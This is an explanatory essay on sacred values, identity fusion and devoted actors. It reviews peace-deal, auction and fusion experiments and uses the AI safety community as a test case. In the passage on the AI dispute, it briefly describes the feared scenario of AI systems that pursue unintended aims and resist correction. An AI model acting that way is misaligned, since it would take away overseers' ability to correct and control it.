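# Sacred values, identity fusion and devotion to causes, with AI safety as a test case

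## The question and the people it concerns

Psychologists and anthropologists use three linked terms to describe people who will not give up a cause in return for money, comfort or safety. A *sacred value* is a value its holder refuses to exchange for any amount of material goods. *Identity fusion* is a person's feeling of being one with a group, another person or a cause, in which each seems to strengthen the other. A *devoted actor* is a person who holds a sacred value, has fused with a group that shares it, and makes serious sacrifices for it. Researchers developed these ideas mostly by studying fighters, believers and partisans. People who dedicate themselves to preventing a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) are a less obvious case, because many of them come from movements that profess to settle questions by evidence and calculation, whereas people with a sacred value refuse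 to calculate what they would trade it for.

Supporting a cause and being devoted to it can look the same. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, all of whom opposed ceding land to the Palestinians. A little over half did not rule it out under extreme circumstances. The other 46% held that the Jewish people may never give up part of the Land of Israel, however great the benefit. A poll that asked only whether they were for or against ceding land would not have distinguished the two groups.

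The researchers randomly assigned settlers to consider one of two hypothetical treaties. In both, Israel would leave 99% of the West Bank, and in one the United States would also pay Israel a billion dollars a year for a hundred years. The money reduced anger and support for violent opposition among settlers who could imagine trading land, but increased both among those who ruled out a trade. Although the settlers were only reporting their reactions to hypothetical deals, the result is hard to explain if those who ruled out a trade simply wanted the land more and were holding out for a better offer.

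### Where the two research programmes came from

Scott Atran, an anthropologist, and Jeremy Ginges, a psychologist, began studying sacred values through the Israeli–Palestinian dispute. They doubted the common diplomatic assumption that adversaries weigh gains against losses and will drop a goal once they stand to lose too much by pursuing it. *How Words Could End a War* (Atran and Ginges, 2009), a newspaper article about the work, describes their surveys of nearly 4,000 Palestinians and Israelis between 2004 and 2008. They also tried out peace deals on politicians. Mousa Abu Marzook, then deputy chairman of Hamas, refused a peace that did not let Palestinian refugees return, and grew angry when the researchers added American aid for rebuilding: "No, we do not sell ourselves for any amount." The surveys are stronger evidence than this interview, because a politician may say such a thing to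 bargain. Ginges and Atran explained the general motive for their research in a later paper. They argued that calculations of self-interest do not adequately explain political violence and self-sacrifice, because people sometimes act on principle even when doing so hurts their prospects.

Swann and Talaifar (2018) trace the idea of fusion to a 2005 conversation in Austin between William Swann, of the University of Texas at Austin, and Ángel Gómez, a visitor from Spain's distance-learning university UNED. They talked about the men who had attacked New York in 2001 and those who had bombed trains in Madrid, and wondered what would make somebody do that for a group.

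Swann and Gómez first looked for an answer in older work, as *Comprehensive Identity fusion theory (CIFT)* (Swann, Klein and Gómez, 2024) recounts. The sociologist Émile Durkheim had written about "collective effervescence", and the anthropologist Victor Turner about sudden, intense feelings of common humanity. These ideas covered the emotions involved but explained little about how the attackers understood their own identity. Social identity theory, the dominant account of groups in social psychology, did deal with identity, but it was meant to explain prejudice and discrimination between groups. In its classic form, the personal self recedes when the group self becomes prominent. Swann and Gómez came to think that in people who make extreme sacrifices, the personal self stays fully active and helps drive what they do for the group.

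They published the first empirical paper in 2009. Gómez et al. (2020) point to dozens of experiments since then, on five continents, in which fusion predicted willingness to fight, kill and die for a group. "Willingness" here usually means what people endorse on a questionnaire, which is far from committing violence. In 2024, Swann and colleagues extended the theory to cover values, ideologies and individual persons as well as groups. Without that extension, it would be awkward to ask whether anyone has fused with AI safety, which is primarily a cause and only loosely a group.

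### The camps in the dispute over AI

The fear behind AI safety is that companies will build systems far more capable than people, and that these systems will pursue aims nobody intended and resist correction. Humanity might then die out, or gradually lose control of its affairs as it hands over more work and decisions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who is among the most influential figures in this line of thought, wrote in *Time* magazine in 2023 that if somebody builds a too-powerful AI under present conditions, he expects everyone on Earth to die soon afterwards. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic (alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), puts the risk of extinction above 10% within a decade. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) connects his estimate to a protest outside Downing Street. The two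 men belong to the same community but hold very different *credences*, the probabilities people give to a claim.

People belong to that community because they share certain concerns, which Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, compares to being a progressive or a conservative. It includes computer scientists who build AI as well as lawyers and philosophers. Many of its members came from two older movements. *Effective altruism*, which took shape at Oxford in the 2010s, uses evidence and cost-effectiveness estimates to decide how to do the most good, and it directed a lot of money and talent into early AI safety research. The *rationalists* are a looser scene, centred on Berkeley and the web forum LessWrong, whose members try to reason more accurately and often attach explicit probabilities to their beliefs. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of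 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, helped build that scene. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* then brought the community's concerns to readers beyond blogs and, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, helped motivate the founding of OpenAI.

For years this community worked mostly out of public view. Its members took research jobs at AI companies, advised governments and wrote for think tanks, an approach that Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls the "inside game". Its results included transparency rules in a 2023 American executive order, which the Trump administration later rescinded. The approach also made the community insular, which members themselves complain about. Transformer cites a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts about what the community was getting wrong, in which the two main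 answers were that it was too insular and that its arguments were too theoretical.

Safety staff inside the companies are the hardest to classify. They are paid by firms that are building the technology they fear. Their defenders note that they have won computing power for alignment research and that they criticise firms with weak safeguards. Felix de Simone, an organiser at the protest group PauseAI US, answers that every leading company is running the same dangerous race, and that some in AI safety still wrongly sort them into good and bad. The job title is almost useless as evidence of devotion, because one researcher may have given up the cause for a good income while another with the same title took the job because it seemed the best way to serve the cause.

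The protest groups are newer. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023 to halt what it calls "dangerous frontier AI". *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the name came from an open letter by the Future of Life Institute, now the group's largest single funder. Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology and used to work on wild animal welfare, runs the separate American organisation. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter were involved in PauseAI until they pressed for illegal civil disobedience and, Elmore says, she threw them out. In 2024 they started Stop AI, which turned to direct action against OpenAI. Both groups reject violence.

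For most of their short history these groups drew tiny crowds. Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI UK, told Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, that only he and the organiser attended its first protest in 2023. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, warned publicly that AI could cause human extinction, and tens of thousands of people signed up to the campaign within days. A nationwide "Freeze AI Now" protest followed in October, and KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026) covered its rally outside OpenAI's headquarters. In November hundreds marched through London with PauseAI UK, according to Anadolu Agency's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* (2026). Far more people signed up than marched, a familiar pattern in politics, where most people who agree with a cause do little for it.

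Members also disagree about whether to have a popular movement. Anton Leicht, a researcher and writer on AI policy, argues that a mass campaign would muddle the policy debate and waste experts' credibility. John Sherman, who runs an organisation that explains the risk to the public, thinks the experts are stuck and need allies who care about jobs, children and data centres. Anyone who claims that "the AI safety community" is or isn't devoted therefore has to specify which part of it they mean.

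*AI optimists*, by contrast, expect advanced AI to be mainly good and oppose slowing or restricting it. One of the best known, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, has dismissed efforts to publicise AI risk as "propaganda". Leading the Future, a network of political campaign funds, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in backing, including from Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. It was set up to support candidates who favour a pro-AI agenda and oppose those who do not. This spending may reflect conviction or commercial interest, and telling the two apart takes as much care here as it does with safety staff on company salaries.

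Climate activists are a third comparison group. They too warn of a danger to the whole world, and some AI campaigners have taken them as a model.

By late 2026 the quarrel had reached people who had never heard of any of these groups. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. More of them worried about people using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents acting on their own (33%). Opinion had also begun to divide along political lines. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* puts concern among American liberals at 61%, up from 42% in 2023, while among conservatives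 it barely moved, from 45% to 44%. In Britain, King Charles urged AI leaders to reassure a worried public, according to IBTimes UK's *King Charles Meets AI Leaders, Saying Humanity Is 'Anxiously' Seeking Reassurance* (2026).

This raises three questions. What are the observable signs of devotion? Does commitment to AI safety show those signs, under tests applied just as strictly to AI optimists and climate activists? And if some people in these camps are devoted, does their devotion affect *updating*, meaning whether they change their credences when the evidence changes?

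### Devotion and truth

Whether advanced AI will escape human control depends on how such systems behave and on what companies and governments do about them. How much a campaigner's sense of self depends on the answer is not evidence on either point, so showing that believers are zealots would not show that the danger is imaginary.

The research on devotion should discourage the shortcut, because it finds devoted people on every side. Atran (2025), *What Sustains Wars*, gives the example of Britain in May 1940, when the War Cabinet resolved not to negotiate with Germany under any circumstances, although its military prospects were bleak. Atran also reports that fighters for the Islamic State and for the secular Marxist PKK were more likely to be devoted actors than soldiers in regular armies. Those two forces fought each other, and their creeds cannot both be true. He mentions the defenders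 of the Alamo too, and adds that their support for slavery is irrelevant to his point, because he is explaining why people hold out rather than judging whether they should.

Suppose an outsider gives a 10% credence to an AI catastrophe and then hears a campaigner warn of one. How much the warning should change that credence depends on how much more likely the campaigner would be to give it if the danger were real than if it were not. If the campaigner would be twice as likely to give it, the outsider's odds double from 1:9 to 2:9, and the credence rises to about 18%. If the campaigner is so devoted that they would be equally likely to give it either way, the credence stays at 10%. It should fall below 10% only if campaigners would be *more* likely to sound the alarm when there was no danger, and it is hard to see why they would be.

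Devotion to a cause can cancel the value of a speaker's testimony without making it evidence for the opposite. Someone who raised their estimate of the risk from 10% to 18% because of a speaker's warnings would have reason to return to 10% on learning that the speaker would have given them regardless, but no reason to go lower. The same reasoning applies to an investor who promises that AI will turn out well. Frazier observes that past critics of new technology often lost their standing once the public decided that they had only been protecting their own interests. Some people lose their standing without being wrong.

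The belief also makes devotion harder to identify. Someone who sincerely puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at one in ten has ordinary cost–benefit reasons to give up a salary or stand outside an office in the rain, even if they hold nothing sacred. Sacrifice alone is therefore not enough to show devotion. The researchers studying the settlers had to vary the material incentives. A study of AI safety would ideally also vary the perceived risk, to see who would stop making these sacrifices if their estimate fell to one in a million.

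## Sacred values and the refusal to trade

Raising the offer, as Ginges and colleagues did with the settlers, can distinguish a sacred value from attitudes that resemble it. A person with a strong preference hates to give something up but will do it for enough in return. A person with a very high price will too, although the sum may be more than anyone will ever offer. Both find a larger offer more attractive. Someone who holds a sacred value won't give it up at any price and may take the offer as an insult.

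A moral conviction need not be sacred. Many people think lying is wrong but would lie to save a life. Strategic rules are harder to tell apart from sacred values, because a person keeps them without exception on the grounds that exceptions are too easy to get wrong. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, give the example of terrorism. Most political terrorists believe that terrorism is justified in their own case, and in hindsight almost none have been right, so even a person who cares only about consequences has good reason to refuse every time. This refusal rests on an estimate of how often people misjudge, so better information could change it, even though it looks absolute to others.

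*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as having infinite or transcendental significance, so that its members must not compare it with ordinary goods or trade it for them. In economic terms, the rate of substitution is infinite, meaning that no finite amount of money makes up for losing even a little of the thing. The definition covers what people say they value. Tetlock and colleagues add that people's choices may contradict what they say, and much of the later debate is about how often this happens.

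A sacred value can also change how a choice feels. Someone facing an offer close to their price will find the decision hard. Hanselmann and Tanner, in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, reasoned that a sacred value can make a decision easier because it rules out one option. In two experiments, they found that difficulty and negative emotion followed different patterns, which fits the idea that an offer can upset a person without tempting them.

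### Taboo and tragic trade-offs

People exchange money for things every day, yet some exchanges offend them. Fiske and Tetlock (1997), in *Taboo Trade-offs*, trace the offence to differences between four kinds of relationship. In *communal sharing*, members of a family or a nation use what they hold in common without keeping accounts. *Authority ranking* orders people by status. *Equality matching* calls for like in return for like, as when friends take turns hosting dinner. *Market pricing* converts everything to a common measure, usually money. A meal can belong to any of the four. A son who asks his mother for the bill after Thanksgiving dinner is applying market pricing to communal sharing, and she will be hurt if he insists.

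A *taboo trade-off* crosses one of these boundaries, typically by exchanging a sacred value for an ordinary good such as money. Fiske and Tetlock think the worst offence is to apply market pricing to something that belongs to communal sharing, such as by offering cash for a kidney. Even seriously considering such an exchange can cast doubt on a person's standing as a friend, parent or citizen. They summarise this as "to compare is to destroy". Cultures draw the boundaries in different places. In nineteenth-century West Africa, people could respectably discuss how many brass rods to give for a wife, but asking the price of a millet field was ridiculous.

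A *tragic trade-off* is a forced choice between two sacred values. In the novel *Sophie's Choice*, a concentration camp guard makes a mother choose between her two children.

Tetlock and colleagues tested whether onlookers judge taboo and tragic choices differently. They gave 228 people a story about Robert, who manages a hospital's resources. In the taboo version, he must decide whether to spend $1 million on a liver transplant for five-year-old Johnny or on other needs, such as equipment and doctors' salaries. In the tragic version, Johnny and another boy both need the only available liver. The researchers also varied what Robert chose and whether he chose quickly or after long thought. They combined readers' ratings into an outrage score from 1 to 7.

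Robert provoked the least outrage, about 1.5, when he quickly chose Johnny over the money. Outrage rose to 3.4 when he made the same choice after long thought, although the boy lived either way. In the tragic version, long thought reduced outrage, which averaged 3.2 when he deliberated and 4.4 when he found the choice easy. These readers were clearly judging more than the outcome. But this doesn't show that they thought a life was literally beyond price, because hesitating over a child's life also reveals something about a man's character.

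The same researchers asked students from campus political groups about buying and selling things like votes, body organs and adoption rights. Outrage averaged 4.5 for these trades, against 2.7 for ordinary purchases such as a house. Conservatives, liberals and socialists all objected, while the twelve libertarians hardly minded. The researchers also looked for *moral cleansing*, the effort to reaffirm one's values after contact with a forbidden thought. They asked the students to volunteer to help oppose a fictitious proposal to legalise the sale of adoption rights. Mainstream liberals and conservatives who had just read the list of trades were more willing to help, at about 5.6 out of 7, than those who got the request before reading it, at about 4.4. Tetlock and colleagues concede that the list may instead have made such proposals look like a more serious political threat.

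### Protected values and quantity

Jonathan Baron, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, studied the same behaviour in public policy and calls such values *protected*. Suppose an agency estimates a forest's value to the public by averaging what people would pay to keep it. If one respondent puts its value at infinity, the average is infinite regardless of the other answers. Lim and Baron describe a typical case in which a person is asked how many species a year should be allowed to die out and answers none, under any circumstances.

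In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) proposed that these values come from rules about what a person may do, rather than from a view of which outcomes are best. That would explain some odd answers that Baron and Leshner describe. People who hold forests as a protected value say they should not buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if the purchase would not affect any forest. They are more reluctant than others to destroy one forest to save several. Many also say destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one, a pattern known as *quantity insensitivity*.

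In one test item, a dam threatens 20 species of fish. Opening it for a month each year would save them but wipe out 2 species downstream. Respondents give the largest number of downstream extinctions at which they would still open the dam. Opening it saves more species than it kills as long as that number is below 20, so a very low answer suggests that the respondent minds causing an extinction more than allowing one. Ritov and Baron (1999), in *Protected values and omission bias*, found that this bias against harmful acts was stronger among people with protected values in all three experiments that tested it. The tendency to ignore the number of acts was weak.

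The answers depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. In *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, Bartels and Medin gave half of their 74 students the usual version and asked the other half a series of yes-or-no questions about whether they would open the dam if it killed 2, 6, 10, 14 or 18 species. Students with more protected values seemed less sensitive to quantity in the usual version (a correlation of −0.57) but more sensitive in the yes-or-no version (+0.38), where they were readier to act when opening the dam saved more species than it killed. Bartels and Medin compare them to the owner of an heirloom, who may refuse to sell it at any price but, after deciding to sell, wants the best price out of respect for it.

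*Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* (Tanner and Medin, 2004) also contradicted the earlier work. In its experiments, people with protected values more often felt obliged to act than forbidden from acting. Indifference to amounts is therefore a poor test of whether someone holds a value sacred. Their reaction to an offer is a better test.

### The peace-deal experiments

In the 2007 experiments, Ginges and colleagues surveyed the settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed the compromises. The researchers called those who ruled out any trade *moral absolutists*. This group made up 54% of the students and roughly 80% of the refugees, larger shares than among the settlers.

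Each sample took part in two experiments, and every deal in them would create two states. In each experiment, a random third of the respondents read a deal on its own, another third read the same deal with an added material incentive, and the rest read it with a symbolic concession by the other side.

| Sample | What their own side gives up | Material sweetener | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
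| Settlers | 99% of the West Bank | $1 billion a year for 100 years from the US | Palestinians give up their right of return |
| Settlers | Recognises the legitimacy of the refugees' right of return, without admitting any | Peace and prosperity, free of war and terrorism | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's right to the Land of Israel |
| Students | Recognises the Jewish people's sacred right to Israel | $1 billion a year for 10 years from Israel | Israel recognises the Palestinians' right to a state and apologises for past wrongs |
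| Students | Sovereignty over East Jerusalem | $1,000 a year per family for 10 years from Israel | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Refugees | The right to return to homes in Israel | $1 billion a year for 100 years from the US and EU | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Refugees | Recognises the Jewish people's right to Israel; refugees settle only in Palestine | Peace and prosperity, free of Israeli violence | Israel recognises the historic legitimacy of the right of return |

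The sweetener backfired among absolutist students and refugees, as it had among the settlers, but it softened the opposition of students who were not absolutists. Contempt for an enemy's money cannot fully explain the backfire, because the money offered to settlers came from the United States, and in one experiment with settlers the sweetener was peace rather than money.

Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists. Among students, the odds of intense anger and disgust fell by about half, and the odds that refugees would report feeling joy on hearing of a suicide attack fell by a similar amount. Among settlers, the odds of intense support for violence fell by about three quarters. The researchers wrote these concessions to add nothing material. The settlers' deal, for example, already stated that Israel would absorb no refugees, so a Palestinian renunciation of the right of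 return would not change where anyone lived. Respondents also did not think the concessions made a deal more likely to work.

Ginges and colleagues quote politicians who reasoned the same way. Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas leader and government spokesman, told an interviewer in 2006 that he could in principle accept a Palestinian state within the 1967 borders. He said that if Israel apologised for 1948, the two sides could talk about negotiating over the right of return.

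The evidence is limited because the deals were hypothetical. The researchers also used one-tailed tests, which make it easier for a predicted result to reach significance, and the fall in settlers' average support for violence after a symbolic concession was still only borderline significant. They randomly assigned the deals but not absolutism, so absolutists may differ from their neighbours in other ways that affect how they respond to an offer. A generous sweetener might also make an unwelcome treaty look more likely to pass, giving its opponents a practical reason to resist harder. Atran, writing for the Library of Social Science (2018), reports that material offers can also backfire among Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians. This makes it less likely that the effect is local, although the same team did the research.

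### Values at auction

Survey respondents can claim to be incorruptible without having to turn down any money. Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012), in *The price of your soul*, offered people real money. They recruited 43 adults and scanned the brains of 32 of them as they read statements ranging from "You are a Pepsi drinker" to "You are willing to kill an innocent human being". Participants then chose one statement from each of 62 opposing pairs.

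After the scan, participants took part in an auction they had not been told about. For each choice, they could name a price between $1 and $100 at which they would sign a document stating the opposite, or they could refuse to sell. A roll of the dice set the offer, and if it exceeded the asking price, the participant received the amount rolled. This removes the usual reason to exaggerate a price. The researchers counted a choice as sacred if the participant refused to sell it.

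On average, participants offered to sell 59% of their answers, and one asked a dollar for each. The scans showed more activity in two regions on the left side of the brain when participants read statements they later refused to sell. One was the temporoparietal junction, which was also more active during choices that participants later said they had based on right and wrong. The other was the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, which earlier research links to recalling rules. Statements they were willing to sell were associated with more activity in parietal areas that were also more active during cost–benefit choices. Berns and colleagues concluded that people retrieve a sacred value as a rule instead of calculating its worth. Six to fourteen months later, participants made the same choice on 96% of the sacred items.

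The sums were small, however. Each participant's payment was the average over all the items, so even a sale at $100 would have added only about $1.60. Berns and colleagues reply that asking prices became rarer towards $100, so a higher ceiling would have changed little. But prices between $1 and $100 are weak evidence of what people would do for a million. The signature was also not binding, so a participant who sold the statement about killing had traded some personal integrity but no one's life. Finally, each of these brain regions takes part in many kinds of thinking, so activity there only suggests rule-following.

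A later imaging study, *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values*, scanned 30 supporters of an Al Qaeda associate while they rated their willingness to fight and die for various values. Sacred values were associated with less activity in parietal cortex, much as in the auction study, but also with less activity in the inferior frontal gyrus, which overlaps the prefrontal area where Berns and colleagues had found more. The tasks were different, so the findings don't directly contradict each other, but they leave the "rule retrieval" account in some doubt. The behavioural results agree better, since here too what people held sacred was stable after six months.

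### Tiny losses and small risks

If losing something is infinitely bad, then any chance of losing it is also infinitely bad, because any fraction of infinity is infinite. A one-in-ten-million risk should therefore be as unacceptable as a one-in-ten risk. Baron and Leshner tested this with a story about genetically engineered wheat that might lower prices or halve child malnutrition in the poorest countries, but might also harm some of the people who ate it or drive wild species to extinction.

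Some respondents said that the wheat was acceptable only if there was no harm, or not even then. Yet when the benefit was certain, they approved it 43% of the time at a one-in-ten-million risk of harm and 7.5% of the time at a one-in-ten risk. Respondents who had not ruled out harm approved it more often, at 86% and 34%, but approval in both groups plainly depended on the odds. In another experiment, people who had said they would allow no chance of harms such as the extinction of a species accepted a one-in-ten-million chance of a single case more than half the time.

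Thinking about exceptions also weakened protected values, which Baron and Leshner call "strong opinions, weakly held". When challenged to find an exception, people found one for 34% of the values. They then gave up 40% of those values, compared with 5% of the rest. Strategic rules do not explain much of this, because respondents chose an answer of that kind in only 9% of cases when it was offered.

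The respondents can be defended on the grounds that a rule against doing something need not forbid every remote risk of it. A person who would never kill for money still drives to work, despite the small chance of killing someone. Baron and Leshner suggest that people may treat very small probabilities as zero. But they also point out that a policy of accepting a risk makes the loss nearly certain if it is applied often enough. A government that takes a 10% chance of losing a species on twenty separate occasions has an 88% chance of losing at least one, so anyone who accepts the policy has, in effect, accepted the loss.

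### The pseudo-sacred objection

Laboratory results of this kind led to the charge that sacred values are only "pseudo-sacred", meaning that people declare them absolute but compromise when the sacrifice becomes too large or the benefit too great. Baron and Leshner note that negotiators often profess an absolute value as a ploy. Gibson's *Making Sense of the Sacred* describes negotiators who deny that sacred values exist and think the right incentive will always work.

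Sincere people can also give way when the wording changes. Tetlock (2003) reports that people outraged by a taboo trade-off often acquiesce once somebody presents it as a routine or tragic one. A hospital that will not pay a million dollars for Johnny's transplant would do better to talk about the other patients the money could save than about salaries. Fiske and Tetlock describe how officials who must make such trades avoid blame by obscuring them, delaying them or passing them to somebody else.

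Even the Israeli–Palestinian conflict offers the sceptics some support. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* reports that representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians evaluated 256 potential deals, and that both groups valued 55 of them above the status quo. The most popular deals brought tangible improvements to daily life, such as freedom of movement, but some of the common ground was symbolic, including recognition of Israel as the nation state of the Jewish people. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a population can favour a deal on average while a determined minority finds it intolerable.

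Defenders of the concept object to the samples. In *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and Axelrod contrast their random surveys of people involved in the conflict with the common reliance on American college student volunteers. A student in Philadelphia loses little by changing her mind about dolphins, whereas many settlers would have had to leave their homes. Defenders can also point to the backfire effect, since someone who is bluffing should soften as the offer rises. Survey respondents have no negotiating partner to impress by feigning anger, as a shrewd bargainer might.

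The defenders expected rewording to work, because on their account a sacred value forbids exchange for material goods but allows a deal in which the other side gives up something equally sacred. This reply could explain any result, since defenders could take a refusal as evidence that the value is sacred and an agreement as evidence that somebody has found the right symbol. Ginges and colleagues avoided this problem by predicting beforehand which offers would anger absolutists and which would calm them.

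Ginges and colleagues asked settlers about giving up 99% of the West Bank, but not about giving up a single hilltop or accepting a slight chance of losing one. Some of the settlers might have been flexible about a hilltop. Baron and Leshner did test small and unlikely losses, but not on people in the middle of a war. Since so many people call a value absolute and then compromise on it, the declaration alone is weak evidence of a sacred value. Growing angrier as the offer improves is much stronger evidence.

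### How a value becomes sacred

Ginges and colleagues observe that people can make a sacred value out of land, hunting a particular animal, or an idea such as obtaining a nuclear weapon. What a society lets people buy and sell also changes over time. During the American Civil War, a wealthy man could pay someone to serve in the army for him. Fiske and Tetlock remark that this seems wrong today.

Researchers have paid most attention to ritual and threat. People who join in costly collective rites show one another that they are committed to the group's norms, and the rites may deepen that commitment. Societies with more intense conflict between groups tend to have costlier rites. Some surveys have linked treating disputed issues as sacred to both religious participation and a sense that the group is in danger, but it is hard to establish which causes which. People may attend more rites because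 they already hold the value sacred, and those who hold a piece of land sacred have more reason to feel threatened when others claim it. Ginges and Atran consider explaining how sacred causes spread through a population, and move a usually small part of it to violence, to be perhaps the greatest challenge for this research.

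## Identity fusion with a group or a cause

Researchers who study identity fusion examine the feeling that a group or a cause is part of who one is, and what people will do for the group or cause because of it. A person can refuse every offer for a piece of land without having this feeling about the land.

Identity fusion theory uses a distinction from older work on groups between the *personal self* and the *social self*. The personal self consists of the qualities that make someone an individual, such as being careful or assertive. The social self consists of group memberships, such as being a Spaniard or a Democrat. According to *When group membership gets personal* (2012), the original statement of the theory, the border between the two becomes unusually porous in a fused person. The 2024 revision by Swann and colleagues divides fusion into two components. *Oneness* is such strong emotional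 closeness to the group that it feels like part of oneself. *Reciprocal strength* is the belief that one makes the group strong and that the group makes one strong in return. A football fan who takes pride in a winning team but doesn't think he does anything for it lacks reciprocal strength.

*Identification* is a more ordinary attachment to a group. People form it so easily that in some experiments they favour a group to which researchers assigned them at random, without having met anyone else in it. Fusion theorists say that someone who merely identifies with a group is loyal to the category and sees its members as interchangeable, while a fused person also cares about them as individuals, much as people care about their relatives. Swann and colleagues add that identified people serve the group partly to feel better about themselves, whereas fused people treat the group as an end in itself.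 The evidence for these contrasts is uneven.

### Circles and statements

Swann, Gómez and colleagues (2009), in *Identity Fusion*, measured fusion by asking people to choose among five drawings of a small circle, which stands for the self, and a larger one, which stands for the group. The circles overlap to different degrees, and only people who choose the drawing with the small circle entirely inside the large one count as fused. When the group is their country, about a fifth of Americans typically choose that drawing, and between 27% and 38% of respondents did in a series of Spanish samples.

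The picture does not show what people mean by choosing it. *On the Nature of Identity Fusion* (Gómez, Buhrmester and colleagues, 2011) therefore introduced a verbal scale of seven statements, which respondents rate from 0 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). "I am one with my country" and "My country is me" express oneness. "I am strong because of my country" and "I make my country strong" express reciprocal strength. Researchers can replace "my country" with another group, a leader or a value. Among nearly 2,000 Spanish students the average score was about 2, so most people do not talk about their country this way. The seven answers are correlated closely enough that a single score describes them better than separate scores for oneness and reciprocal strength. The scale therefore cannot show whether someone has one without the other.

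The picture measure correlated at 0.56 with Mael and Ashforth's identification scale, but at only 0.26 and 0.23 with two others. (The 2024 revision mistakenly attributes these figures to the verbal scale.) Mael and Ashforth's items include feeling personally insulted when someone criticises the group. When Gómez and colleagues gave both this scale and the verbal fusion scale to 1,000 students, the answers formed two clusters, one for each scale. Fusion scores were also more stable over six months, with a test-retest correlation of 0.71, compared with 0.44 for identification.

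Fusion does not seem to be a personality trait. Fusion scores were almost unrelated to empathy and aggressiveness, and people who are fused with their country are hardly more likely than others to be fused with their religion. Researchers therefore have to ask about fusion with a specific group or cause.

### Challenging the personal self

If a fused person's personal self stays active and works together with the group, unsettling that self should change what the person will do for the group. Fusion researchers call this cooperation *identity synergy*. To test it, they used Swann's earlier finding that people want others to see them as they see themselves, even when that view is unflattering, because being seen this way makes the world predictable. A boy who thinks he is shy may be unsettled to hear that he is confident, and may look for a way to reassert who he is. A fused person could do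 that by acting for the group.

Gómez and colleagues tried this with 137 Spanish secondary school pupils, whose average age was just under 16. The pupils described their personalities in questionnaires and completed the fusion measures seven months later. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. After the fusion measures, pupils in two of the groups each read a report, supposedly by psychologists who had studied their earlier answers. In one group, the report matched the pupil's own view of themselves on four of five traits, such as being shy, nervous or stubborn. In the other, it was more flattering than the pupil's own view on four of the five. The third group got no report. All the pupils then rated, from 0 to 6, how far they endorsed fighting and dying for Spain.

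| Average endorsement of fighting and dying for Spain | No report | Matching report | Flattering report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fused pupils (picture measure) | 2.65 | 2.18 | 4.06 |
| Other pupils | 1.45 | 1.67 | 1.71 |

The flattering report sharply raised endorsement among fused pupils but made no significant difference to the others. Its effect did not depend on how strongly pupils identified with the group. It seems unlikely that praise simply emboldened the fused pupils, because the report called them things like calm and trusting, which wouldn't normally make someone more warlike, and the same praise had no significant effect on their classmates.

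The comparison between the flattering report and no report rests on only 27 fused teenagers, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The result replicated two experiments from 2009, and researchers have since unsettled or activated the personal self in other ways. Fused people became more willing to fight for the group after they imagined an attack on themselves, and after others ostracised them for their personal preferences. Another series of experiments measured an action rather than answers on a questionnaire. Students rode an exercise bike, ran sprints or played dodgeball, on the theory that bodily arousal also activates the personal self. Fused students then made a modest sacrifice, giving more of their own money to a group member in need.

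### Fusion with values, causes and leaders

The theory originally had four principles. Besides identity synergy, it held that fused people use their own initiative on the group's behalf, that they feel close to its individual members, and that fusion is irrevocable. Most of this makes little sense for an abstraction such as democracy, which has no individual members to feel close to. To extend the theory beyond groups, Swann and colleagues rebuilt it around identity synergy alone, so that anything with a distinct identity could be a target of fusion. They also conceded that fusion can weaken.

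Researchers have studied fusion with causes and individuals as well as with groups. A survey of Spaniards after Russia's invasion of Ukraine measured fusion with Ukraine, with freedom and with President Zelensky, and each kind of fusion independently predicted willingness to fight for Ukraine or for freedom. Imprisoned jihadists felt more fused with their religion than with Muslims as a group, and were more willing to make sacrifices for it. *Shared dysphoric experiences activate identity fusion, but not forever* lists gun rights and climate action among the targets of fusion that researchers have studied.

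Swann and colleagues suggest that three properties make a target easier to fuse with:

- *Clarity* means that the target is well defined. Patriotism should attract more fusion than something as vague as happiness.
- *Consistency* means that it keeps providing what first attracted the person. Some jihadists left their group when they saw that its members did not live by the values it professed.
- *Congruence* means that it fits with the person's other commitments. It is easier to fuse with a movement if one has already fused with its principles.

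They present these as likely influences and say the topic still needs research. Congruence would explain what they call *fusion clusters*, in which a person fuses with several related targets that reinforce one another. A jihadist may feel fused with Islam, God, the Prophet and his fellow fighters at once. Someone in AI safety could likewise be fused with the aim of preventing a catastrophe, the community that pursues that aim, or one of its leading figures. A study that measured only fusion with the community would miss a person who dislikes the community but has built their life around the aim.

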